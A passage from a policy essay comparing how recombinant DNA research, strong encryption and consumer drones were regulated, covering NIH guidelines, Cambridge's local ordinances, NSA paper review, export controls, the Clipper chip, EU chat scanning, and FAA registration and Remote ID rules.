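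The breach put nobody in danger. Tests completed in May 1977 showed that pBR322 in weakened bacteria was the safest system available, so when Ullrich repeated the experiment within the rules, he used a less safe plasmid than he had the first time. But the episode shows how competition can weaken a norm. The need to publish had probably discouraged secret breaches of the 1974 pause. If the judge was right, the UCSF group got round that deterrent by publishing the result under the name of a different plasmid. A few weeks' lead was also worth more than before, because it could now bring a patent and a contract as well as credit. The NIH's committee met only four times a year, while the competing laboratories were working around the clock. Yi quotes an observer in Boyer's laboratory who wrote that it seemed "almost chic not to know the NIH rules".

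The NIH could punish people who needed its money, but it had no such power over companies. In 1980 Martin Cline, a doctor at the University of California, Los Angeles, put recombinant DNA into two patients abroad without approval. He resigned as head of his department and lost several grants, and for three years he had to attach the investigators' report to new grant applications.

### What voluntary compliance consisted of

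Genentech found a lawful way round the strictest rules. The guidelines were strict about natural animal and human DNA because a fragment might carry unknown and harmful sequences along with the wanted gene. A gene assembled from scratch would contain nothing unknown. Boyer arranged for chemists at the City of Hope Hospital, near Los Angeles, to build one, and in 1978 the team used it to make human insulin in bacteria. One of the chemists, Arthur Riggs, later said that the controversy had changed the plan. The rival Harvard group, led by Walter Gilbert, took its experiments to a high-containment laboratory at Porton Down, the British germ warfare research centre. Genentech's route was safer and faster, so in this case the rules improved the technology, though they weren't designed to.

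Companies including Genentech and Eli Lilly also voluntarily sent proposals to the NIH's committee for review. Around 1980, the committee began writing safety standards for production in large vats. Its meetings had been public, so members had to decide whether to close them when a company wanted to protect trade secrets.

A company that stopped cooperating faced no penalty from the NIH, but it had other reasons to comply. Cook-Deegan thinks that privately funded researchers feared a breach would destroy public trust and threaten the whole field. Stanford University said it would require companies licensing its cloning patent to follow the guidelines. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* says that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and other agencies compelled private laboratories to comply, though Johnson, writing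 for Congress in 1982, described industry's compliance as voluntary. The agencies' powers probably mattered most to firms that would later need their approval to sell a product.

### Cambridge writes its own rules

Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), did apply its laboratory rules to companies, as Scheffler (2025) describes in *Asilomar Goes Underground*. In 1976 Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory. It announced the required public meeting in a newspaper's classified advertisements without mentioning recombinant DNA, and few people came. Mayor Alfred Vellucci learned of the plan in June from a cover story headlined "Biohazards at Harvard". He had spent years picking fights with the university, and he represented a crowded industrial district whose residents were used to living with hazards that others created.

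State law allowed towns to prevent "causes of sickness", and the Cambridge city council used this power to halt recombinant DNA work for three months. It also appointed a review board that included clerical workers, doctors, neighbourhood leaders and a former mayor. The board ran its inquiry like a court and required proof beyond reasonable doubt that the research was safe. In January 1977 it recommended letting the research continue under the NIH guidelines, with extra restrictions and health checks for laboratory staff. The council wrote these requirements into law, banned P4 work and created a Cambridge Biohazards Committee to oversee the universities' own committees. David Baltimore, one of the organisers of Asilomar, complained to MIT that the city now forbade experiments that the NIH allowed.

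The city's power came from public health law, so it applied no matter who paid for the research. Biogen, which Gilbert and other scientists had founded in Geneva in 1978, was the first company to test this. When it looked for an American site in 1980, an investor warned it about Cambridge's rules. But its scientific advisers wanted to be close to Harvard and MIT, and other towns nearby might later impose rules too. Biogen then discovered that the council had accidentally repealed the ordinance in 1978, and worked with the city to revive it.

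The council passed the new version by eight votes to one in April 1981. It worked as a licence. A company needed separate permission to grow bacteria on a large scale, and it had to accept inspections and pay for health and environmental safeguards. Biogen also promised to sterilise its waste, since some nearby buildings still had leaky wooden sewer pipes. It refused only an annual review of its permit, because the city might then cancel the permit and shut down a laboratory that had cost millions. The two sides settled on annual inspections.

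On 4 June 1982 a Biogen technician poured five gallons (19 litres) of engineered *E. coli* down a sink. The company was then seeking permission for a pilot factory that would grow bacteria at a hundred times the scale the city allowed. It insisted the organism was harmless, but its president still took water samples from sewer drains and answered questions from city officials. The licence had not prevented the mistake, but it gave the city a named company to question and a pending application it could refuse. The factory opened about a year later, and Vellucci, by then keen on the tax revenue, attended the ceremony.

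### Why companies came to want the rules

Genetics Institute, another Harvard spin-off, first tried to avoid Cambridge. In late 1980 it began planning a laboratory in neighbouring Somerville, which had no recombinant DNA ordinance because no university there did the work. About 200 residents came to a meeting early in 1981, the aldermen refused a permit, and the city considered a complete ban. The company then opened a laboratory in Boston, where it again faced organised opposition from residents and had no room for a factory. In 1982 it moved to Cambridge. Somerville had turned out to be riskier for the company than Cambridge, despite Cambridge's strict rules, because Somerville's residents had not yet debated the research.

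A laboratory could cost four times as much as ordinary offices and was hard to convert to any other use. Venture investors preferred to pay for scientists, so companies had to borrow for buildings, and banks were wary of firms with no profits. A protest that delayed construction could put the loan at risk, so banks and landlords asked the Cambridge committee for documents showing that a company had the city's approval.

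The industry itself began to promote the rules. In the early 1990s the Massachusetts Biotechnology Council offered towns a model ordinance based on Cambridge's, in which the local board of health approved projects without public hearings. From 2009 the council rated towns from bronze to platinum on how ready they were for biotechnology, and copying Cambridge's rules was the clearest way to earn platinum. By 2024 ninety communities in the Boston area had such regulations.

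Boston's experience may not apply everywhere. In California, Genentech settled in industrial South San Francisco partly to escape the demands for regulation it saw in places like Berkeley. Another company, Cetus, put its recombinant DNA laboratories in Emeryville, and when that town passed rules too, Cetus stayed, hoping nobody would enforce them. Companies tolerated Cambridge's terms because they wanted to be near its universities, and a town with less to offer might have lost them. The industry's model also kept the predictability that companies valued but dropped the public hearings that had given residents a say.

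### The federal rules loosen

The NIH's committee began revising its guidelines in January 1977, seven months after they appeared. The first changes took two years, but later ones came quickly.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| January 1979 | The NIH exempts many experiments, lowers containment for others and adopts a procedure for further revisions |
| January 1980 | It lowers containment for some work with the laboratory strain K12, which about 80% of studies used |
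| July 1981 | It exempts research with K12 |
| April 1982 | It simplifies the remaining rules, which stay compulsory for institutions with NIH funds |

In April 1981 Baltimore and Allan Campbell proposed going further by making the guidelines a voluntary code with no penalties. In February 1982 the committee instead voted 17 to 3 for a version by Susan Gottesman that kept the guidelines compulsory and required advance review of certain experiments.

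Products needed different oversight from laboratory research. In June 1986 the White House published the Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology, which divided products among existing agencies. The FDA regulated medicines and most foods, the Department of Agriculture regulated crops, and the Environmental Protection Agency regulated pesticides and many engineered microbes. Officials were to judge a product by its properties and use, not by whether gene splicing had produced it. The framework partly filled the gap Congress had left, because these agencies had legal power over companies. Private laboratory research still depended mainly on voluntary compliance and local rules.

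The NIH's committee turned to gene therapy, which treats patients by putting genes into their cells. From 1990 it reviewed these trials in public, while the FDA reviewed the same trials in private. In July 1996 the NIH's director, Harold Varmus, proposed abolishing the committee and leaving approval to the FDA. NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research* (1996) reports that industry replies favoured ending the committee's approval role by 11 to 0, patient and consumer groups opposed it by 6 to 0, and the total was 23 for and 24 against. In 1997 the NIH gave up its power to approve trials but kept a smaller committee to discuss novel ones. It argued rightly that its approval duplicated the FDA's, since only the FDA had legal authority. Opponents replied that the FDA did not routinely consider ethics and could now ignore the committee's advice.

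### Evidence or commercial pressure

The rules were loosened up to 1979 mostly because of evidence that the research was safe. The revision began when Genentech was nine months old and had nothing to sell. Fredrickson admits that the first drafters had consulted too few infection experts, who knew how unlikely K12 was to cause an epidemic. Biologists also discovered that animal genes are interrupted by stretches of DNA that bacteria cannot remove, so a stray animal gene was unlikely to make a working protein in a bacterium. By then no experiment had caused harm.

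Commercial pressure is hard to separate from scientists' own impatience. Yi argues that the pursuit of patents and profit helped relax the guidelines, and the exemptions of 1980 and 1981 came just as companies were scaling up. But Baltimore, who had helped call the original pause, was among those who pushed hardest for a voluntary code, and university researchers also wanted to beat their rivals. Other industrial countries relaxed their rules at roughly the same pace, which suggests that the evidence would have led to looser rules anyway. LeRoy Walters, who served on the committee, estimates in his foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that the whole process delayed research by two or three years at most.

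Lobbying had more effect on who held power over the technology than on containment. The evidence justified weaker containment, but it did not settle whether companies should have to report their work or whether gene therapy decisions should be made in public. Scientists helped defeat a bill that would have bound companies, and in 1996 every industry reply that addressed the committee's approval role favoured ending it.

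## Restricting knowledge that is already public: encryption

Encrypting a message takes only a computer and a published method, whereas splicing genes in 1974 required a plasmid or an enzyme from one of a few laboratories. The US government nevertheless spent more than twenty years trying to limit the spread of strong encryption by reviewing research papers, licensing exports and promoting a telephone chip that would let police decrypt calls.

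### Keys and key length

An encryption method is a procedure for scrambling a message, and a key is a secret number that determines how the procedure scrambles it. The method is usually public. An eavesdropper without the key can try every possible key until readable text appears, so security depends partly on the number of possible keys. Engineers measure a key's length in bits, each of which is 0 or 1, so every extra bit doubles the number of possible keys.

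In the 1990s US companies could easily get permission to export software with 40-bit keys, while the government's own standard for civilian data used 56 bits. The 16 extra bits give 65,536 times as many keys, so a computer that could try every 40-bit key in an hour would need about seven and a half years to try every 56-bit key. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that tried about 90 billion keys a second. It found a 56-bit key in 56 hours.

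| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all at 90 billion a second |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 12 seconds |
| 56 bits | 72,000 trillion | 9 days |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10^38 | more than 10^20 years |

Two people also need a way to agree on a key. Until the 1970s they had to meet or send a courier, which was impractical for strangers. Diffie and Hellman's 1976 paper showed how they could agree on one over a public channel. Suppose Alice and Bob publicly agree on the numbers 2 and 29. Alice secretly picks 5, works out 2^5 = 32, divides by 29 and sends Bob the remainder, 3. Bob secretly picks 12, works out 2^12 = 4,096, divides by 29 and sends Alice the remainder, 7. Alice then raises 7 to the power of 5, Bob raises 3 to the power of 12, and after dividing by 29 both get a remainder of 16, a number that neither of them sent. An eavesdropper who saw 2, 29, 3 and 7 could find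 the secret powers by trial and error, but nobody has published a practical way to find them when the dividing number has more than 600 digits.

### Asking researchers to submit their papers

The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and protects the US government's own. It feared that open research would give other governments codes it could not break and alert them to weaknesses in the codes they already used. It also worried about American equipment, because it was designing machines to last until 2030.

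In 1977 the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) was preparing a symposium on new encryption methods when Joseph Meyer warned in a letter that the talks might break arms export law. Meyer gave only his home address but worked for the NSA. According to Wallerstein's *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (1982), the IEEE went ahead, but professors presented some of their students' papers so that the speakers would have their universities' legal backing. The government took no action, and the NSA's director later said that Meyer had acted on his own.

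Secrecy orders had legal force, but they could bind only inventors who had applied for a patent. A researcher who published a method without seeking a patent never came to the Patent Office's attention. When George Davida of the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee sought a patent on an encryption device, the Patent Office threatened him with two years in prison and a $10,000 fine if he disclosed how it worked. Three engineers in Seattle received a similar order for a cheap voice scrambler. After public protests, the government lifted both orders in 1978.

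The NSA then tried working through the National Science Foundation (NSF), which paid for much of the research. The NSF agreed to show it grant proposals but refused to accept unexplained objections. In 1980 the NSA objected to proposals by Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest, who with Adi Shamir had invented the most widely used form of public-key encryption. The NSF funded both. Adleman's grant required him to report any results that might need to be classified and to delay publishing them for up to sixty days while officials decided. The NIH had used its grants to enforce the recombinant DNA rules, but the NSF was unwilling to do the same for the NSA.

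A nine-member Public Cryptography Study Group, which included the NSA's general counsel, looked for a compromise. It rejected compulsory review, partly because its members, who had no security clearances and had not asked for any, could not tell how much secrecy was necessary. In 1981 it proposed a voluntary scheme in which authors would send papers to the NSA when they submitted them to a journal. The NSA would explain any changes it wanted as fully as it could, and an author who disagreed could appeal to a five-person committee. Authors who took part would not have to comply. Davida, the only dissenter, thought it would be hard to separate basic research from knowledge about working systems, and feared that a voluntary scheme would lead to a compulsory one.

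By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers under its scheme and found a problem with two, which it settled with the authors. Those 46 papers were a sizable share for a field with a few dozen researchers and fewer than 100 papers a year, so the scheme was not ignored, but it restricted almost nothing. The law review article *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment* judged that it had failed. The NSA worried that a "blockbuster" paper might slip through, but the most important one had appeared five years before the scheme began.

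Like the biologists who worked on gene splicing, cryptographers were a small group of colleagues who depended on one main public funder, yet they developed no lasting norm of restraint. The biologists had proposed their own pause because they could see how an experiment might hurt somebody, whereas cryptographers had to take the NSA's word for the danger. Many cryptographers also believed that publishing a method made it safer, because outsiders would find its flaws. The National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) recalls that a 1982 National Academy of Sciences review similarly concluded that "security through secrecy" would discourage research and eventually weaken the country. Secrecy had already failed to keep the idea from outsiders. Mathematicians at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, had found the same methods in the early 1970s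 and told nobody outside government until 1997, long after others had rediscovered them.

### Licensing exports

US law treated encryption products as munitions, so exporting one required a licence from the State Department, which consulted the NSA. Americans could use any encryption they liked at home. In 1992 the government agreed with the software industry to quickly approve exports of products with 40-bit keys.

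Identifiable companies with foreign customers complied with the export rules. Netscape made a 128-bit version of its web browser for Americans and a 40-bit version for everyone else. In 1996 Lotus, which sold office software, gave foreign customers 64-bit keys but encrypted 24 of the bits so that the NSA could read them and had only 40 left to guess. A 40-bit key gave little protection. In August 1995 the French researcher Damien Doligez broke a message from Netscape's export version in eight days, using spare time on about 120 workstations and a few larger machines.

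Individuals who gave software away were harder to control. In June 1991 Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program that gave ordinary computer users public-key encryption. Copies appeared on the internet and soon spread abroad. Federal investigators spent three years deciding whether Zimmermann had illegally exported a munition, then dropped the case in January 1996 without charges. Convicting him would not have recalled the copies already in circulation, and the same would be true today of convicting someone who released an open-weight AI model.

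The rules were also difficult to defend in court. In 1994 the State Department let the engineer Phil Karn export a book containing the code of several encryption programs, but refused to let him export the same code on a disk. PGP's supporters used this distinction by printing its code as a book, which volunteers in Europe scanned back into a computer. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley who wanted to publish an encryption program, sued in 1995, arguing that the licence requirement restricted his speech. A federal judge agreed, and so did an appeals panel in May 1999. The court withdrew the panel's opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before they did. In April 2000, in a case brought by the law professor Peter Junger, another appeals court ruled that the US Constitution's guarantee of free speech covers computer code.

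The government loosened the rules in steps. At the end of 1996 it moved civilian encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's ordinary export controls. It also allowed companies to export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to develop a way for police to recover keys. In 1998 it dropped that condition for 56-bit products and allowed exports of stronger ones for banks and some other industries. From January 2000 companies could sell retail products with keys of any length to most countries after a single technical review.

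Foreign competition probably did more than the lawsuits to loosen American export controls on encryption. Researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries in 1999, so a foreign buyer who could not get strong encryption from an American company could get it elsewhere. The controls were costing American companies sales without making the codes of foreign governments or criminals any easier to break.

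The controls slowed mass use of a known technique for several years. For most of the 1990s, the software that ordinary people outside the United States used had weak encryption by default, and few of them looked for anything better. This helped an agency that intercepts foreign communications in bulk, even though careful targets could protect their messages by downloading PGP. The controls also lost American companies sales and left their customers less secure.

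### Weak code that outlived the rules

The export rules weakened security long after they had ended. They had also required export versions to use numbers of only 512 bits when agreeing on a key by public-key methods. Such numbers are easier to attack than ordinary keys of the same length, so they had to be longer than the 40-bit keys they protected. Web servers kept the old export settings so that they could still connect to old browsers, and the code remained in place after people had forgotten about it.

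In March 2015 researchers disclosed a flaw they named FREAK. An attacker who controlled part of the network, such as a public Wi-Fi point, could make a modern browser and server use the export settings, then factor the 512-bit number in several hours with about $100 of rented computing. About a third of the websites with certificates that browsers trusted accepted the weak settings, including some belonging to the NSA, the White House and the FBI.

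Two months later another team described Logjam, an attack on export versions of the Diffie-Hellman method. Most servers that still allowed these versions used the same 512-bit prime. After a week of calculation on that prime, the team could break a connection in about a minute. Roughly 8% of the million most popular websites were vulnerable.

Once someone had found the flaws, browser makers repaired them within weeks by removing the export settings. Nobody knows how often criminals or spies had already used them. Both attacks were possible only because the licensing rules had required software makers to write a weak version.

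### A chip with a spare key

Export licences did not stop Americans from encrypting their own calls. On 16 April 1993 the White House announced "a voluntary program to improve security and privacy of telephone communications" (quoted in ACM 1994). Manufacturers would put a government-designed chip called Clipper into their telephones. Its 80-bit keys were far stronger than anything a company could easily export, but the government would keep a spare key to every chip, an arrangement known as key escrow.

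Each chip had its own serial number and permanent key, and the makers split the key between two federal agencies. They could do this without giving either agency any useful information about the key. If the key is 1011, for example, one agency could receive random digits, such as 0110, and the other 1101, which has a 1 wherever the random digits differ from the key and a 0 wherever they match. Either half alone fits every possible key equally well, but anyone with both halves can rebuild the key.

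At the start of a call, the two telephones agreed on a temporary key. The chip encrypted that key with its own permanent key and sent it with its serial number in a block of data called the law enforcement access field. Police with a warrant could record the call, read the serial number with a key common to all the chips, and ask both agencies for their halves of the permanent key. They could then recover the temporary key and listen to the call.

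No private company or caller had to use the Clipper chip. The government hoped its own purchases would make it cheap and common enough for others to choose, a plan that relied on the increasing returns Arthur described. But buyers had little reason to want a telephone that cost more and let someone else listen in, and the government remained the only large customer. In a 1994 Time/CNN poll, 80% of Americans opposed the scheme after hearing what it was.

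The encryption method was secret, so nobody outside government could check it properly or use it in ordinary software. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a flaw in the access field. The receiving chip checked the field with a 16-bit code, which has only 65,536 possible values, so Blaze could submit made-up fields until the chip accepted one, which took less than an hour. A caller could then use the strong encryption without police being able to decrypt the call.

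Foreign buyers had even less reason to trust a telephone whose keys were held in Washington, and manufacturers abroad could sell them one without escrow. The plan had failed by 1996. The government then offered easier export licences to companies that built their own key recovery systems, but few accepted. In 1997 eleven cryptographers, including Diffie and Rivest, warned that a store of keys for millions of people would be costly to run and would attract thieves.

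Clipper might have done better if the government had made it compulsory in the United States before PGP and its rivals appeared. It would still have had to compete with foreign products, and the flaw Blaze found would have been in every telephone.

### Phones that their makers cannot unlock

Strong encryption later spread because companies turned it on for their customers. From 2014 Apple encrypted iPhones by default in a way it could not undo. In 2016 WhatsApp finished adding end-to-end encryption for more than a billion users, which means only the sender's and recipient's devices hold the keys. Police now had to deal with criminals whose phones and messages were encrypted by default.

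In December 2015 a couple killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The FBI had a warrant to search the work iPhone of one of the killers but could not unlock it. The phone could delay attempts to guess its passcode and erase its contents after ten wrong guesses. Without these limits a computer could try all 10,000 four-digit codes in under 15 minutes, at about 80 milliseconds each. In February 2016 a judge ordered Apple to write software that removed the limits.

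Apple refused, arguing that it would have to create a tool that could open other iPhones, and that governments everywhere would ask for it. The FBI replied that it wanted help with a single phone whose owner, the killer's employer, had agreed to the search. On 28 March the FBI withdrew the case because an outside company had found a way into the phone. The case set no precedent, although a judge in New York had refused to issue a similar order a month earlier. A Justice Department review in 2018 found that the FBI had not tried all its own technical options before going to court.

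In January 2025 the British government secretly ordered Apple to keep the ability to read the contents of customers' iCloud accounts. Privacy International's *PI Apple TCN Challenge* explains that the order was a technical capability notice under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, and that recipients are forbidden to reveal such notices. The target was Advanced Data Protection, an optional feature that keeps the encryption keys on customers' devices. In February, Apple stopped offering the feature in Britain instead of building a way to access the data. According to court papers described in Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple's appeal against Home Office backdoor*, the order covered users worldwide.

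The US government objected, and in August 2025 announced that Britain had agreed to drop the demand. A second order followed within weeks, reportedly limited to British users, which EFF (2025) thought no better than the first. Apple has since brought another complaint, as Liberty (2026) reported in August. On 19 November 2026 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears such cases, confirmed for the first time that Apple had received a notice. *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* (Martin, 2026) reports that the tribunal has not yet ruled on whether the notice is lawful, and that the main hearing is due in the first half of 2027.

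The government argues that a judge can authorise a search of a criminal's home, car or post, and that online data should be no different. It also says that elected governments and judges, not technology companies, should decide on public safety. That is a reasonable view of who should decide, but it does not answer the engineering objection. A locksmith can open one house without weakening the lock next door, but Apple cannot keep the ability to read a suspect's account under Advanced Data Protection without keeping it for everyone who uses the feature. In 2024 hackers linked to China broke into US telephone companies and reached the systems the companies maintained for court-ordered wiretaps. US officials then advised people to use encrypted messaging.

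### Scanning private messages in Europe

The European Commission proposed a law in May 2022 that could have required messaging services to search for child sexual abuse material, including in encrypted chats. Because a service cannot read such chats, software on the phone would have had to check each image or message before encrypting it, a method called client-side scanning. The European Parliament rejected this, and the member states eventually did too (Rudl 2026, *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*).

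The negotiations have since turned to voluntary scanning of messages that are not end-to-end encrypted. Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and the social app Yubo do this scanning, which needs an exemption from EU privacy law. The old exemption lapsed after 3 April 2026 because negotiators failed to agree on an extension. In July the EU adopted a new one that lasts until April 2028 and excludes end-to-end encrypted messages, such as those on WhatsApp and Signal, according to Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026).

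Police depend on the reports that scanning produces. Agence Europe's *Europol fears a sharp slowdown in investigations into online child sexual abuse* reported that, before the old exemption ended, Europol's director, Catherine de Bolle, expressed grave concern and stressed the material's importance to investigations. Images of abuse harm victims again each time someone shares them, and many victims cannot report the crime themselves. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes such images, argues that software can match copies of known images effectively while preserving privacy. A coalition of child rights groups wants permanent rules that also cover grooming, in which an adult approaches a child online to abuse them.

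Critics accept the aim but distrust the method. Software can match known images fairly reliably, but it is much harder for it to judge whether a new photograph shows abuse or a conversation is grooming. If software checked a billion messages a day and wrongly flagged one in 10,000, it would flag 100,000 innocent messages daily. Scanning on the phone would also put a program on every user's phone that compares private content with a list someone else controls, and a government could later add other things to the list. In 2021 a group of security researchers called this bulk interception spread across everyone's devices. Apple announced a plan that year to check photographs on customers' phones and dropped it in December 2022. Patrick Breyer, who campaigns against the proposal, reported on 1 December 2026 that nearly 600 scientists had signed an open letter against indiscriminate scanning (*EU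 Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate*, 2026).

In early December 2026 the permanent law was still unsettled. At least nine countries wanted services to be free to search for known images, new images and grooming, according to a German diplomatic cable that *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026) summarises. Parliament wanted to limit searches to specific suspects and known images, with a judge's approval. By late November the negotiators had provisionally agreed to leave encrypted messages out. But *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026) reported on 2 December that Ireland, which chairs the member states' talks, had proposed dropping the explicit protection for encrypted messages. The German Bar Association warned that this could allow client-side scanning. The negotiators hoped to finish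 on 8 December, and without a deal the July exemption would continue to apply.

A law of this kind can change WhatsApp because Meta owns it and wants to do business in Europe. It would have much less effect on offenders willing to install a free program from elsewhere. Supporters can fairly reply that many offenders are careless and use whatever is on their phones, which is also why the 40-bit limit worked for a time. How much scanning would help therefore depends on how many offenders would switch programs, and nobody has good figures for that.

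### The tools that survived

Government standards have lasted best, because people adopt them by choice. The 56-bit Data Encryption Standard of 1977 led to accusations that the NSA had deliberately weakened it. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Involvement of NSA in the Development of the Data Encryption Standard* reports that an inquiry found the NSA had persuaded IBM, the designer, that a shorter key was enough but had not tampered with the design. To replace it, the US standards agency held an open competition, which a Belgian design won in 2000, and phones and browsers worldwide now use that design. This influence depends on trust. In 2013 leaked documents suggested that the NSA had planted a weakness in another standard, for generating random numbers, and the standards agency withdrew it the following year.

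Police can also still get messages by searching a device under a warrant, because a message has to be readable on the phone that receives it. The research group Upturn found in 2020 that at least 2,000 US police agencies had bought tools for extracting data from phones. That same year French and Dutch police broke into EncroChat, an encrypted phone service popular with criminals, and read its users' messages. Europol had linked the operation to more than 6,500 arrests by 2023. This work is expensive, so police have to choose their targets, and it does not weaken everyone else's encryption. But it depends on flaws the maker has not yet repaired, so police have a reason to keep those flaws secret even though criminals might find them too.

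Legal orders can require a company to hand over data it holds, such as stored email, account details and records of who contacted whom, but they yield little if the company has designed its service to hold almost nothing. When a US grand jury demanded a user's records from Signal in 2016, the company could supply only the dates when the account was created and last connected. A government can go further and order a company to redesign its service, but this works only if the country can punish the company, and the company may withdraw the feature instead, as Apple did in Britain.

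## Licensing devices that are already on sale: drones

PGP spread without anyone needing official permission. A camera drone is nearly as easy to get, but its owner has to fly it through airspace that a government agency already controls. In the United States, that agency is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Starting in 2015, it imposed registration, safety tests and identification signals on people who had bought their drones before any of these requirements existed.

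### Model-aircraft clubs and the 2012 law

Hobbyists had flown radio-controlled model aircraft for decades before camera drones appeared. Many belonged to clubs with their own fields, a national safety code and insurance. Experienced members could correct a newcomer or send a reckless flyer home. In 1981 the FAA added a page of voluntary advice, such as staying below 400 feet (about 120 metres) and notifying nearby airports.

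According to Judge Kavanaugh's opinion in *John Taylor v. Michael Huerta* (2017), the FAA announced in 2007 that its mandatory rules covered commercial drones, but it left hobbyists under the voluntary advice. In 2012 Congress wrote this approach into law by forbidding the FAA to make any new rule about model aircraft. The law defined these as unmanned aircraft that people fly for recreation and keep in sight, which included shop-bought camera drones flown that way. The FAA could still punish a hobbyist who endangered other aircraft.

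Most buyers of camera drones never joined the clubs. A drone that holds its position by satellite navigation can take off from a back garden, so its owner doesn't need a runway or a teacher. A 2025 survey described in the FAA's 2026 forecast still shows the difference. People who flew only model aircraft averaged 143 flights a year, 120 of them at recognised flying sites. People who flew only drones averaged 26, with 3 at such sites. Congress had protected a norm that worked because club members watched one another, and had extended it to people who flew where no other member could see them.

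### From exemptions to a licence for commercial pilots

Commercial drone flights were illegal without the FAA's approval, and the agency had no standard procedure for granting it. From 2014 it exempted companies one at a time, starting with film-makers, and usually required whoever flew the drone to hold a licence to fly crewed aircraft.

The FAA's legal authority to punish drone operators was uncertain at first. In 2011 Raphael Pirker flew a foam model plane around the University of Virginia to take pictures for an advertising agency, and the FAA sought a $10,000 fine. A judge dismissed the case in March 2014 because the FAA had never made an enforceable rule for such aircraft. That November the National Transportation Safety Board, which hears appeals, ruled that drones are aircraft and that the general ban on careless or reckless flying applies to them. Pirker later settled for $1,100.

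In June 2016 the FAA replaced most of the exemptions with Part 107, a set of rules for commercial drones weighing less than 55 pounds (25 kg). A commercial operator has to do the following:

1. **Qualify.** The pilot must be at least 16 and pass a test on subjects such as airspace and weather at an approved centre. Existing aircraft pilots can take an online course instead. After a security check, the FAA issues a remote pilot certificate, and the holder must refresh the training every two years.
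2. **Register.** The owner registers each drone separately, renews the registration every three years and marks the number on the outside.
3. **Check the airspace.** Near most airports the pilot needs permission, usually through an app that compares the request with the FAA's map of height limits. The pilot also inspects the drone before take-off.
4. **Fly within limits.** The drone must normally stay below 400 feet and within sight, and give way to other aircraft.
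5. **Report accidents.** The pilot must tell the FAA within ten days if someone is seriously hurt or if damage to other people's property exceeds $500.

A pilot who needs to break a flight limit can apply for a waiver. The FAA has also relaxed some of the limits as it gained experience. The FAA's *Operation of Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems Over People* (2021) created four categories of drone that can fly over people, three of them based on how badly the drone could injure someone.

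Part 107 gave businesses a reason to seek a licence because it let an ordinary employee legally do work that had previously required an exemption and a trained pilot. More than 90% of those who take the test pass, and the FAA had issued over 493,000 remote pilot certificates by December 2025. Hobbyists gained much less from regulation because they could already fly.

### Registering the hobbyists

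The FAA began registering hobbyists on 21 December 2015, in time for drones given as Christmas presents. Anyone with a drone between 0.55 and 55 pounds (250 g to 25 kg) had to give a name and contact details, pay $5 and mark the drone with a number. One registration covered all of a hobbyist's drones. The Washington Times (2016) reported maximum penalties of $27,000 in fines and three years in prison. By February 2016 the FAA had more than 325,000 registrations.

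John Taylor, a model-aircraft hobbyist near Washington, DC, sued, arguing that the 2012 law forbade exactly this kind of rule. The FAA replied that federal law had always required owners to register aircraft and that it had merely stopped making an exception for hobbyists. The court rejected this argument because the rule imposed fees, duties and penalties on people who had never had to deal with the agency. In May 2017 it struck down the rule for hobby aircraft, with Kavanaugh remarking that "Statutory interpretation does not get much simpler." By then, about 760,000 hobbyists had registered, according to Kelley Drye's *That Won't Fly*.

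Congress restored the rule seven months after this defeat, in a defence bill in December 2017. The following month the Flight Safety Foundation reported that the register had reached one million, including 878,000 hobbyists. In October 2018 Congress repealed the 2012 ban itself. Hobbyists now also have to pass a free online safety test and get permission to fly near most airports.

The FAA therefore lacked the power to regulate most drone owners for most of the years in which drones became a mass-market product. Congress had withheld that power mainly with model aircraft clubs in mind, not because it misjudged the danger of camera drones. The definition that fitted the clubs' aircraft happened to fit camera drones too.

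### Remote ID: adding a signal to drones already sold

Registration helps police only if they can read the number, and nobody can read a small label on a drone 300 feet up. The FAA addressed this with Remote ID, a radio signal that a drone broadcasts in flight, giving an identifying number, the drone's position and height, and the controller's position. *Drones* (2024), from Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), compares the signal to a digital licence plate. Someone nearby can pick it up with a suitable phone, but needs the FAA's records to match the number to an owner.

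Makers had to build Remote ID into new drones. For drones already sold, the FAA offered owners two other ways to comply:

| Drone | What the owner has to do | Where it can fly |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in Remote ID | Add its serial number to the registration | Wherever the ordinary rules allow |
| Older or home-built, with an add-on module | Attach a small transmitter and register its number; hobbyists can move it between aircraft | The same, but always within sight |
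| No Remote ID | Nothing | Only inside an area the FAA has recognised for the purpose |

The remote ID module broadcasts the take-off point instead of the controller's position because it has no connection to the controller. At the end of 2025 there were 2,655 FAA-recognised identification areas, most of which let clubs keep flying at their own fields.

Some newer drones needed only a software update, but an older drone could comply only if its owner bought and attached a module. Modules were scarce when the broadcast requirement took effect in September 2023, so the FAA delayed full enforcement until 16 March 2024.

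Retrofitting lets owners keep drones they have already paid for, and it doesn't depend on the original maker still being in business. It suits a feature that works independently of the rest of the machine, such as a transmitter. But each owner has to buy a part that brings them no benefit, and hardly anyone checks whether they have. Rupprecht Law, an aviation law practice, examined the registered drones of four makers and found that 4,612 of them, or 62%, appeared not to comply. Almost no owners whose drones lacked built-in Remote ID seemed to have added a module. The count covers only about 7,500 aircraft, so it does not give a national rate, but it suggests that a maker's software update reaches far more old drones than a part each owner must fit.

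### How many people comply

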